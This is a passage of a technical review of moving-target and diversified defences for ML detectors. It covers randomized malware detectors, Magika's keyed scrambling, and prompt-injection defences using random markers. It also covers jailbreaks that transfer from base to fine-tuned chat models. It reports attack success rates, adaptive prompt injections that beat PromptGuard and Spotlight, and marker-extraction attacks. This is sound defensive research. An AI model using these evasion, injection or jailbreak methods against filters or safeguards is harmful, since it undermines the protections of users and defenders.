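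In the hardest test on Android malware, where every input was designed to evade detection, the best version of StratDef caught 52.6%, while a majority vote caught at most 30%. StratDef was also faster than voting because it ran only one model per file. However, some single models with heavy adversarial training caught just over 50% in the same test, so most of StratDef's protection may have come from the strength of its models, with random choice adding little. The attackers had the training data but didn't know which models StratDef used or how it chose among them.

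### Four moving-target systems under attack

Rashid and Such, who designed StratDef, later ran a broader test in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023). They attacked four moving-target systems (StratDef, Morphence, DeepMTD and MTDeep) and, for comparison, two voting ensembles and a single neural network with adversarial training. They used about 230 malicious test programs from each of three collections: DREBIN and AndroZoo, which contain Android programs, and SLEIPNIR, which contains Windows programs.

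Some attackers could see only the defense's verdicts, and others also had its training data. Neither group knew that the defense was a moving-target system, although Rashid and Such designed one of their attacks with that possibility in mind. The table shows results for attackers who saw only verdicts. The substitute-model figures count only files that had already evaded the attacker's own models.

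| Programs | Highest evasion rate, using substitute models | Average evasion rate, querying the defense directly | How often a successful file beat StratDef again |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 96% | 72% | 95% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 96% | 90% | 65% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 42% | 69% | 53% |

The averages cover all seven defenses, most of which failed within 100 queries on the Android programs and 150 on the Windows programs. In some tests, moving-target systems did no better than the single neural network.

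The last column comes closest to measuring the effect of the coin flip in the two-detector game. Rashid and Such resubmitted each successful file 100 times. Against Morphence, DeepMTD, MTDeep and the voting ensembles, the files succeeded every time. Against StratDef, they succeeded 53% of the time on average for Windows programs, close to the 50% expected from a coin flip between two unlike detectors. At that rate, an attacker needs about two attempts. On DREBIN the average was 95%, so StratDef's random choice gave almost no protection against a file that had already worked once.

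Two of the systems hardly changed the models they used, because DeepMTD made new models only when it was idle and MTDeep's method for choosing probabilities settled on a single model. Rashid and Such could also estimate how often Morphence replaced its pool of models, which could let an attacker finish an attack before the next change.

StratDef held up best against attacks that used substitute models, which succeeded less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo. This supports mixing different kinds of model, though the result comes from StratDef's own designers. StratDef did much worse against some direct-query attacks, especially when the attacker had the training data. An ensemble using the "any" rule was also hard to beat, but it had far more false alarms than most other defenses.

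Rashid and Such recommend combining different kinds of model and changing them on a schedule that users can't influence. They also advise designers to assume that attackers will learn the system's settings. Finally, they recommend adding a way to detect attacks in progress, because a moving-target system can't do this by itself. In terms of the two-detector game, this raises the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker blocked, which the earlier table suggests may matter more than adding models.

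### Why attacking one network helps against another

Random choice among image classifiers can fail even when the attacker needs several steps to build an evasion. A network's gradient shows how its error changes as each part of an input changes, so an attacker with access to it knows which small changes will increase the error most. If a defender switches networks between steps but their gradients point the same way, the attacker is barely slowed down, because progress against one network carries over to the next. That progress is lost when the gradients point in unrelated directions.

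*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) tested random choice among models in a simulated contest on small photographs. In each round the defender picked a network at random, and the attacker received that network's gradient and took one step. The attacker had up to 20 rounds to cause an error.

| Networks the defender chose from | Average rounds before the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|
| One with ordinary training | 2.2 to 2.4 |
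| Three with ordinary training | 4.6 |
| One with adversarial training | 8.1 to 8.5 |
| Two with the same design, one trained each way | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| Three with adversarial training | 9.7 |

Choosing randomly among three ordinarily trained networks doubled the time to failure, but a single adversarially trained network lasted even longer. Choosing among three adversarially trained networks added only one or two rounds. Pairing a strong network with a weak one was worse than using the strong one alone, as in the game with unequal detectors.

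Ahmed and colleagues then compared the changes that two different network designs led the attacker to make. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.83 to 0.97. For images of this size, two random directions would almost always score close to 0. Each comparison used a single image, so the exact values may not generalize, but they fit the results of the contest. All the networks had learned from the same photographs, which may be why their weaknesses were so similar.

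An attacker outside the organisation usually has no access to gradients, so this experiment is harsher than most real attacks. But it tests whether random choice still protects a defender whose models have leaked or are public. In this case, the main effect of random choice was to delay the attacker slightly.

The result is consistent with earlier work. In 2017, He, Wei and colleagues reported that ensembles of weak defenses are not strong. Other researchers tried training the members of an ensemble to differ from one another. Ahmed and colleagues report that the 2017 paper and later work by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed this strategy to be ineffective, and that moving-target systems have the same shortcomings. They don't regard the idea as hopeless. Ordinary and adversarial training aim to reduce errors and don't encourage networks to have different gradients, so Ahmed and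 colleagues propose training networks specifically to have them. They hadn't yet tested this in their contest.

### When randomness comes with a proof

Randomized smoothing adds randomness to the input rather than to the choice of model, and it can provide a mathematical guarantee. A classifier labels many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and the system returns the most common label. If the vote is too close, the system can decline to answer.

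The guarantee works because a small change to an input barely changes the set of noisy copies it produces. If nearly all the copies of the original get the same answer, most copies of the altered version must get that answer too. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed how to calculate the size of change that the vote can withstand. With two possible answers, noise of standard deviation σ, and a winning answer that has probability p across all possible noisy copies, no change smaller than

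σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the formula measures a change as the straight-line distance between the two inputs. The guaranteed distance is 0.25σ if p is 60%, 1.28σ if it is 90% and 2.33σ if it is 99%. This holds against any attacker, including one who knows the model and the method in full.

More noise extends the guaranteed distance but also hides details the classifier needs, so the system makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs or declines to answer more often.

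It also takes a lot of computation. A defender can't test every possible noisy copy, so has to estimate p from a sample. If all of 100 copies get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 93.3%, which guarantees a distance of 1.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, a thousand times as many, the guaranteed distance rises to 3.8σ, only about two and a half times as far.

The guarantee is also of limited use for detecting malware. It suits images because attackers usually want changes too small for people to notice, whereas malware authors can change a file a great deal as long as the program still runs.

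Even in randomized smoothing, most of the practical protection may come from the vote among noisy copies of an image. Lucas and colleagues compared the standard method, which draws fresh noise each time, with a version that reuses the same noise patterns. Once each verdict used about five copies, the two resisted a gradient-based attack equally well. Fresh noise did worse when the attacker could resubmit an image many times, even with 100 copies per verdict.

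The result was more mixed for DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a second model to clean it up. Under attack, DiffPure classified 88% of images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, so varying the noise did help. But a little variation was enough, and it didn't have to be unpredictable, since alternating between two fixed patterns raised the figure to 83% and three patterns did as well as fresh noise.

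### Randomized prompts and rotating filters

A language model that reads emails or files for a defender is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text and the model follows them. Developers often place markers around untrusted text to separate it from their own instructions. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) argues that predictable prompts make attacks easier to design and proposes picking the markers at random for each request.

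The proposal used a pool of 84 marker pairs. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) reports that it kept attack success below 2% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and at about 8% on a Llama 3 model. Those rates are low for one attempt but not reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time, independently at each attempt, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

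The pool is also public, and an attacker who learns which pair of markers the system used can exploit that pair when it comes up again. Dorzhiev and Liu therefore generated a new pair for every request. On Llama 3.3, one attack's success rate fell from 88% to 38%, and another's fell from 9% to zero. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first attack's rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. A different attack made the model reveal its markers every time under either method, but a revealed pair was useless for later requests if the system never reused it.

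It isn't clear that unpredictability caused the improvement on Llama. The attacks were fixed texts that didn't adapt to earlier responses, and the model revealed no markers in the tests that produced those figures. Unlike the old markers, the new ones also contained the words BEGIN and END, which might have helped the model recognise the untrusted text. Reusing one of the new pairs of markers for every request would have tested that explanation.

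The new markers include 96 bits of random-looking characters, far more than the memory randomization described earlier used. The attack still succeeded 38% of the time, because a model can obey an instruction inside the markers even if the attacker doesn't know the markers.

Studies of adaptive attackers give more reason for caution, although they don't isolate the effect of randomization. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports adaptive attacks against two existing defenses. They succeeded 94% of the time against PromptGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, and 99% of the time against Spotlight, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it.

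*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense setups, trying to extract secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail used ordinary program code to check the model's responses before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That kind of check works when the defender knows exactly which secret must not appear, but it is harder to apply to a filter that must decide whether an unfamiliar message is malicious.

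No published study appears to have tested a rotating set of language-model filters against an adaptive attacker. Bouchard's test of six leading models gives a rough idea of what rotation might achieve. Rotation would not have stopped the 58% of attack prompts that got past all six models. Each of the other prompts got past at least one. If the defender picked one of the six at random each time and the models behaved consistently, an attacker who kept resending one of those prompts would need at most six attempts on average.

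## Can each deployment have its own variant, and is local fine-tuning different enough?

An attacker who keeps resending a file to a rotating pool of models will eventually reach one that the file evades. With per-deployment variants, each organisation runs one fixed, private version of the detector, so resending the same file gives the attacker no extra chances. The protection then depends on whether the organisation's detector catches files built to evade another version.

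Google faced this question after the attack on Magika, the model that identifies file types for Gmail. Nasr and colleagues tried six ways of making Gmail's private version differ from the public one, but a well-equipped attacker could overcome most of them.

### Why a wrong file label matters

Gmail doesn't have the resources to run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment. A fast check first looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, Magika and some older tools identify the file's type, and Gmail passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. A PDF mislabelled as a Windows program might go to a scanner that is poorly suited to finding malicious code in PDFs.

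Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. With the exact parameters of Gmail's model, Nasr and colleagues could make it mislabel 90% of files in seven common formats by changing 13 bytes, and the altered files still worked. A complete attack on Gmail is harder than fooling the model, because other rules also affect which scanner receives a file.

### Differences that an attacker could imitate

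In each test, the attacker knew how Google had trained the private model and could collect similar files to train substitutes.

The simplest change was to retrain Magika from a different random starting point. Files altered by 10 bytes to fool a single substitute network then evaded the retrained, private one 35% of the time instead of about 90%. But an attacker can train several substitutes. A file that fools all of them probably exploits a mistake that most such networks make, so the private one is likely to make it too. As the researchers added substitutes, the attack became almost as effective as one made directly on the private network.

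They next gave the private model a different architecture, changing the number and size of its layers. An attacker with one substitute then had to change more bytes and succeeded less often. Training substitutes with various architectures made the attack stronger again but didn't guarantee success.

A third version still read 1,536 bytes in three pieces, but from different parts of the file, and the attacker didn't know where each piece started or how long it was. Evasions built on one substitute succeeded far less often. The researchers then trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each with its own random guess at the positions, and the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who first used the live system's verdicts to narrow down the positions needed less computing power.

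Adversarial training makes the private model both different and harder to fool. It worked against small changes, but nearly every attack succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the model had trained on. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% with training against 10-byte changes and to below 90% with training against 15-byte changes.

The fifth attempt altered the public model instead of the private one, using a method that Hong, Carlini and Kurakin proposed in 2023. Because evasions tend to transfer when two networks' gradients point the same way, the researchers fine-tuned the public model to minimise

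labelling error + λ × similarity between the two models' gradients,

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. The public model stayed accurate, and evasions built on it transferred less well. Then the attacker used the same method to train more substitutes, and the number of changed bytes needed for 90% success dropped sharply.

In each of these tests except adversarial training, the attacker overcame the difference by producing many models with the same kind of variation and finding files that fooled nearly all of them. The attacker did not need to reconstruct the private model.

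### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Google settled on a method based on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. The system divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with a secret key before the neural network reads it. Google trains the network to recognise file types from files scrambled this way. An attacker's substitute learns from files scrambled with a different key, so a change that misleads the substitute has a different effect once it is scrambled with the real key.

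Google scrambles each block with only one round of AES. The usual ten or more would leave the network almost nothing to recognise. In a standard AES round, each output byte depends on four of the block's 16 input bytes, so a familiar sequence at the start of a PDF still leaves a consistent trace. After two rounds, each output byte depends on all 16, which helps explain why accuracy fell as the number of rounds increased.

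To test the method, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitutes with different keys and looked for files that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, only 20% of these files fooled the private model. Some of those successes may not have been transfer, because changing that many bytes at random also causes mistakes. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

The result also suggests how well separate keys might protect separate customers. An attacker who had obtained the models of 512 other organisations, each with its own key, would be in much the same position as the attacker in this test. Google, however, made one private version for all of Gmail, so an evasion that beats it works against every Gmail user whose attachments pass through it.

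The number of changed bytes is also an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort, since nobody inspects the bytes of a PDF. The researchers found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 altered bytes, and acknowledge that a determined attacker could change more.

The key doesn't stop an attacker from testing files on the live system either. Attacks that queried the private model directly succeeded more often than attacks transferred from other models. An insider with the parameters and the key could still fool the model, and evasions developed against unrelated models might also work on it.

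Nasr and colleagues suspect that scrambling works here because file types have distinct patterns. A model that detects malicious programs or fraudulent emails relies on subtler patterns, which even one round of scrambling might destroy. The researchers leave that question to future work.

### Being different and being hard to approximate

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. A design is hard to keep secret because many people handle it, and it is expensive to replace, whereas an army that loses a key can issue another. By the same principle, a variant of a defensive AI should be judged by what an attacker still lacks after learning how the vendor makes variants.

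By that standard, hidden reading positions are a weaker secret than the number of combinations suggests. If each of the three pieces could start up to 200 bytes earlier or later, there would be about 64 million combinations (401³). The researchers needed at most 4,096 guesses, fewer than one for every 15,000 combinations. Their guesses didn't have to be exact, because a network that reads from byte 40 makes many of the same mistakes as one that reads from byte 45.

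A nearly correct guess at a good key doesn't help an attacker. With full AES, for example, a key with one wrong bit produces output as useless as a random key would. Google's single round of AES is much weaker, and anyone who could see files before and after scrambling could easily work out the key. But an attacker outside Google sees only how Gmail treats a file, which reveals much less.

Even so, the key provides much less protection than its length suggests. An AES key has at least 128 bits, but if an evasion succeeds against one in five randomly keyed models, the protection is equivalent to only 2.3 bits of randomness. The network behind the scrambling still learns to separate the same file types from similar examples, and some of its mistakes come from the task rather than the key.

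### Training models not to share weaknesses

A vendor that makes all the variants can train them together and penalise shared weaknesses. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) did this in *What's in the box?!*. They proposed giving each user one model at random from a set of "adversarially disjoint" models, which do the same job but fail on different evasions.

During training, their method takes an image x and finds the small change δ that would most increase model B's error. It then adds a penalty to model A's training if the same change also increases A's error:

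penalty = max(error of A on x + δ − error of A on x, 0).

It applies this penalty in both directions and to different pairs of models. It also adds a second penalty for gradients that point the same way across models.

The table shows the percentage of small photographs that the models classified correctly. The comparison models had adversarial training and differed only in their random starting points.

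| Images | Adversarial training | Three disjoint models | Eight disjoint models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85 | 94 | 94 |
| Gradient attack built on another model in the set | 59 | 96 | 90 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack designed to transfer, built on another model in the set | 8 | 90 | 79 |
| Gradient attack built on the same model | about 46 | 0 | 0 |

Disjoint training greatly reduced the transfer of attacks between models, with almost no loss of accuracy. It made the models' weaknesses different without reducing them, so each model was still defenceless against an attacker who had a copy of it. Adversarial training protected a user better when their own model had leaked.

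With three models, the penalty that separates gradients gave only 21% accuracy under a transferred attack when used alone. The penalty on shared errors gave 86% alone, and the two together gave 96%. The method Nasr and colleagues tested on Magika relied on separating gradients, so a penalty on shared errors might have done better there.

It might still have failed against their attacker, who trained new substitutes. Abdelnabi and Fritz assumed that the attacker had no training data and could obtain models only from the vendor's set. The penalties make the models in a set differ from one another, but don't specifically make them differ from a model trained outside it.

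The other difficulty is the size of the pool of models. With eight models, one customer in eight has the same model as the attacker. If the vendor assigned models at random, an attacker who bought copies under different names would need about 22 purchases on average to collect all eight. In a set of four image classifiers, the fourth still classified 97% of images correctly when evasions were built on the other three, but evasions built on all four fooled all of them almost every time.

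A set of 1,000 models would contain 499,500 pairs to keep disjoint. Abdelnabi and Fritz had trouble even with five models, and got good results only by comparing three randomly chosen models at a time. Adding a fifth model to four already trained ones worked less well than training all five together. A vendor would therefore struggle to make another disjoint model each time a customer signed up.

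### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Most organisations that want their own version of a model will fine-tune an existing one. This produces different parameters for every organisation, and often noticeably different behaviour. An attacker may still be able to download the base model and use it as a substitute for all the models fine-tuned from it.

Early research on image models suggested that fine-tuning may not make variants different enough to stop attacks from transferring. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) found that evasions transferred better between two networks when one was fine-tuned from the other than when they were trained independently. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that attacks built on a public image model remained highly effective after full fine-tuning, which can adjust all of a model's parameters.

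A lighter form of customisation leaves the public model's parameters unchanged and trains only a small added part for the organisation's own task. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems using only the public model, without knowing the task. The same altered image could mislead both a system that classified images and one that divided them into regions. Customising a model this way therefore offers little protection against an attacker who has the public version.

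The most detailed evidence on language models comes from *One Leak Away* by Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025). They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They fine-tuned each of eight open chat models in five ways: two for general instructions, two for programming and one for mathematics. The attacker had the base model and could fine-tune other copies of it, but never saw or queried the fine-tuned target.

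The table shows the percentage of prompts that worked on both the base model and its fine-tuned version, for four of the eight base models. The last column is for a defense described below.

| Base model | Older attack | Strongest attack | Strongest attack, after a secret change to the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 9 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma 7B | 24 | 67 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 76 | 28 |
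| DeepSeek 7B | 17 | 89 | 31 |

Fine-tuning looked fairly protective against the older attack. The strongest attack, which Tan and colleagues designed to find prompts that survive fine-tuning, worked 63% to 89% of the time across the eight base models. If 1,000 organisations each fine-tuned the same base model, a typical prompt from this attack would work on well over half of their models.

Full fine-tuning was hardly safer here than low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the base model's parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. With the same training data, attack success rates for the two methods differed by no more than four percentage points. Further training on human preferences helped a little more, lowering attack success by 5 to 13 points. Such fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to a language model to avoid damaging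 its general abilities, and this may also preserve the model's weaknesses.

The fine-tuned versions' weaknesses were detectable in the base model before fine-tuning. A simple classifier using only the base model's internal activity could predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that the classifier had never encountered. It was right at least about 75% of the time for versions of Llama 2 7B.

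Starting from a different base model helped, but not reliably. Attack prompts usually worked best on models fine-tuned from the one the attacker had used, but in many pairings with a different base model they still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

These experiments measured refusals by chat models, and none of the five fine-tuning tasks aimed to improve those refusals. A bank that fine-tunes a phishing detector on its own email trains the judgement that the attacker wants to fool, so its detector might move further from the base model. In a test closer to that situation, Tan and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful requests and proper refusals to the fine-tuning data. Attack success fell by between 3 and 20 points, but most of the strongest attack's prompts still worked.

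### What local tuning does improve

Adapting a model to its environment can be worthwhile even if it adds little diversity. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to search its own products for flaws. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that about 30% of the models' findings were false alarms at first, but the rate fell as the company trained the models on the environment they were searching.

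Axios gives no later rate and doesn't explain what the training involved. It may have meant giving the models information about the products instead of changing their parameters. The benefit makes sense either way, because a model with information about a company's software can identify when a suspicious function is unreachable or when another program has already checked the input.

Adapted versions of a model can raise different false alarms and still be vulnerable to the same evasions. Suppose a hospital and a bank each adapt the same model to their own systems. The two versions may soon classify many ordinary events differently, since a 3 a.m. login is normal in a hospital and odd at a bank. This shows that both have learned local patterns, but it gives little information about whether a carefully altered input that fools one will fool the other. To find that out, the hospital and the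 bank would have to build evasions on the base model and on one adapted version, then test them on the other adapted version.

### Is there a secret key for a language model?

Gmail's method is hard to apply to language models. Google could train Magika on scrambled bytes because Magika is small. A language model is trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, and it would not work on scrambled text unless its developer repeated much of that training for every key.

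The nearest tested equivalent is the secret change in the last column of the table above. Before fine-tuning, the defender shuffles some of the base model's neurons and rescales some of its parameters in pairs, so that the two changes in each pair cancel out. A secret key determines the arrangement. The altered model gives the same outputs as the original, but after fine-tuning, the strongest attack succeeded only 16% to 34% of the time across the eight base models. Guessing the key didn't help much. For three base models, the best of ten random guesses reached an average success rate of about 30%, and each guess took around 12 hours of GPU time.

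The change had little effect on ordinary work. One fine-tuned model scored 29.3% on a mathematics test with the change and 28.3% without it. The proportion of valid programs it wrote fell from 83% to 80% on one programming task and from 100% to 96% on another.

It isn't obvious why the method works so well. The protection presumably comes from the rescaling, which alters how strongly each parameter responds to training. Shuffling neurons shouldn't affect the fine-tuning, because training treats a neuron the same way wherever it is. The method doesn't protect the base model, whose outputs stay the same. Other researchers should reproduce the result before a defender relies on it, and test the method on detectors as well as chat models.

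Other proposals put the secret in the text that the model reads. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes detectors that ask a language model to repeat a secret key while it reads an untrusted document. If instructions in the document distract the model, it may fail to repeat the key, which triggers an alarm. The key shows whether the model is still following its instructions, but it doesn't change how the model interprets the document. The detector would miss an injected instruction that didn't stop the model from repeating the key.

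A secret in the prompt is also hard to keep, as the adaptive attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* showed. A defender can replace a stolen secret, but only after noticing the theft.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defense that rewrites each prompt according to a rule before the model reads it. The rule could act as a key if every organisation had its own. However, the experiments used fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the defense, and the paper claims no protection against an attacker who knows the rule. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defense should be tested against an attacker who knows how the system makes its rules but not which one it uses. The paper describes that situation as realistic but doesn't test it.

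Some researchers have built keys into the model itself to control who can use it. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) proposes a language model that gives useful answers only to requests carrying the right key, and a dummy response to all others. This could stop a thief from using a stolen model. It wouldn't protect an email filter from evasion, because the filter has to read messages from strangers and would supply the key itself for each one.

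A defender who wants a keyed language model therefore has one promising but lightly tested option, which requires access to the model's parameters. An organisation that rents a model over the internet usually lacks that access, so only the vendor could provide a keyed version. The vendor would then have to fine-tune and maintain a separate model for each customer.

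## What does diversification cost in accuracy, money and upkeep?

Different detectors are rarely equally good, so a defender who wants variety usually has to give some of the work to a weaker one. If one detector misses 5% of ordinary attacks and another misses 15%, a defender who flips a coin to choose between them misses 10%, twice as many as with the better detector alone. The coin flip is worthwhile only if it stops enough attacks designed to evade the better detector to outweigh those extra misses.

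### How many attacks have to be adaptive?

Suppose an adaptive attacker's altered files get past the stronger detector 90% of the time and the weaker one 50% of the time. When the coin flip selects the weaker detector, the chance of missing an ordinary attack rises by 10 percentage points, and the chance of missing an adaptive one falls by 40. These effects cancel out when adaptive attacks make up 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, of all attacks. Below that share, the defender misses fewer attacks by always using the stronger detector.

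| How often the altered files also beat the weaker detector | Success against the coin flip | Break-even share of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 80% | 85% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | The coin flip never pays |

Using the weaker detector less often doesn't change the break-even share, as long as the attacker keeps targeting the better one. If the defender gives the weaker detector a tenth of the work, the loss on ordinary attacks and the gain on adaptive ones shrink in the same proportion. A smaller gap in quality does lower the break-even share. If the weaker detector missed 7% of ordinary attacks instead of 15%, the share would fall from the 20% in the table to about 5%.

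The table allows the attacker one attempt per file. If the attacker can resend a file and the defender flips the coin again each time, the break-even share in the first row rises from 12.5% to 23% with two attempts and 41% with three. By the sixth attempt, the coin flip stops fewer adaptive attacks than the better detector would alone. (This assumes that each detector always gives the same verdict on the same file, and that the two verdicts are unrelated.)

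Few defenders know what share of the attacks they face are adaptive, but they can consider how much damage such attacks would do. If an adaptive attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share in the first row falls to 1.4%. A bank that expects skilled attackers might therefore accept a loss of accuracy that would not be worthwhile for a small shop.

Keeping a randomized defense accurate can remove most of its randomness. Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026) calculated in *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection* that some configurations of StratDef, the system that switches between malware detectors, would use a single model 98.6% of the time when a strong, intense attack is expected. They also describe MTDroid, an Android malware detector that votes among several variants of each of its models. Adding variants made it harder to evade but less accurate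 on ordinary files. Google faced a similar trade-off when adversarial training made Magika less accurate.

Weak models do less harm in an ensemble. If the defender raises the alarm when either detector flags a file, the pair can't miss more attacks than the better detector alone. If their errors were independent, the pair above would miss only 0.75% of attacks. However, the defender would get more false alarms and have to run a second model.

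*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a small test on the blog I've done some things, gives an example of a weak model contributing. It tested whether various models could find nine flaws that Claude Mythos had discovered. Among the models tested, only Claude Opus had found one of the hard flaws until Gemma 4, a small open model, found it too. Gemma had extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing, so luck may have played a part.

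### How far do second-best models trail?

Public tests give some idea of how much quality a defender gives up by using a second model, but most measure how well models find or exploit flaws, which may not predict how well they filter email.

In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

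On some tasks, the leading models perform almost equally well. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) ranks AI agents by how many of 100 purpose-built web targets they can break into without seeing the source code. In late November, Claude Opus 5 had solved 22, while Grok 4.6 and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had each solved 21. A difference of one target could easily be chance, so a defender who alternated among the three for this kind of work would lose almost no accuracy. But the ranking may leave out stronger models, because it excludes 11 of the 31 tested configurations, which refused too many tasks on safety grounds.

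On harder tasks, one model can succeed almost every time while another always fails. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so customers may get less help from the public versions. A defender who alternated between Astra and Sol when testing a well-protected network would probably waste half the effort.

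There is a similar gap in exploit writing. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the open model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Google's V8 engine. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, another open model. But Kimi K3 didn't run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 on average.

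Better tooling can matter more than the choice of model. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes a Semgrep test on one common type of web flaw, with scores that reflect both misses and false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a plain prompt, and the best Claude model scored 37% in Anthropic's coding agent. In Semgrep's own system, which first maps where an attacker could send requests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one dataset. Still, a team with limited time might gain more from improving one model's tools than from adding a second model.

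### Paying for several models

Choosing one model at random costs, on average, the mean of the models' prices, while running them all as an ensemble costs the sum. If one model is far more expensive than the others, the ensemble may cost hardly more than that model alone. In BB Arena's test, Claude Opus 5 cost $923 to run and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $33. Someone already running Opus could add DeepSeek for less than 4% more, but someone running only DeepSeek would pay nearly 29 times as much after adding Opus. AISI also found price differences between models on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In another, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Prices also differed widely in Echo's comparison of three flaw finders.

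An ensemble takes as long as its slowest model if the models run in parallel, or the sum of their times if they run in sequence. The top three models in BB Arena's ranking each took about 24 minutes per target, so running all three would take about 25 minutes in parallel or 73 in sequence. The delay hardly matters for a weekly code review, but an email filter has to work much faster.

A cascade reduces cost and delay by running a cheap model on everything and sending only the doubtful cases to a better one. If the first model costs 1 cent per file, the second costs 20 cents, and the first passes on 5% of files, the average cost is 2 cents per file, compared with 21 cents for running both models on every file. Similarly, DeepMTD, an image classifier with many slightly different networks, can run its networks one at a time and stop once enough of them agree.

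The saving weakens protection, because the second model never sees an attack that the first confidently judges harmless. Suppose the first model misses 10% of attacks and is unsure about half of those, and the second would catch 80% of whatever the first misses. Then 2% of attacks get through if both models check every file, but 6% get through in the cascade. An adaptive attacker can get more through by modifying each file until the first model is sure it is harmless. The second model then never checks the file, so it doesn't help however different it is from the first.

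Defenders can partly close this gap by also sending the second model a random sample of the confidently accepted files. Checking 1% of them would add about a fifth of a cent per file in the example. If an attacker sends out 300 copies of a malicious file that the second model recognises, the chance that it checks at least one is 95%. Copies that arrived before that check will have got through, but the defender can still find and remove them.

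Some cascades send only alarms to the second model. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare describes searching its own code for flaws this way. One agent looks for flaws, and another, with a different prompt and model, tries to disprove what the first reports. Cloudflare found this much more effective than telling one agent to be careful, though it gives no figures. The second agent can't report flaws of its own, so this reduces false alarms but doesn't recover flaws the first agent missed.

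### The shortage of people to check findings

AI has made software flaws much cheaper to find, but people still check many of the reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and that outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them.

Anthropic's publications support these figures. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the same day, gives the total of 23,019 and says Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects. Help Net Security says 281 projects were scanned, but Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes Anthropic's website as saying that 281 projects had received reports. Of the 1,900 candidates reviewed, 1,726 (90.8%) were real flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing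 Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) records the same percentage from the dashboard's launch.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has reported, before anyone has checked it. The dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in November, shows how the backlog has grown.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
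|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |
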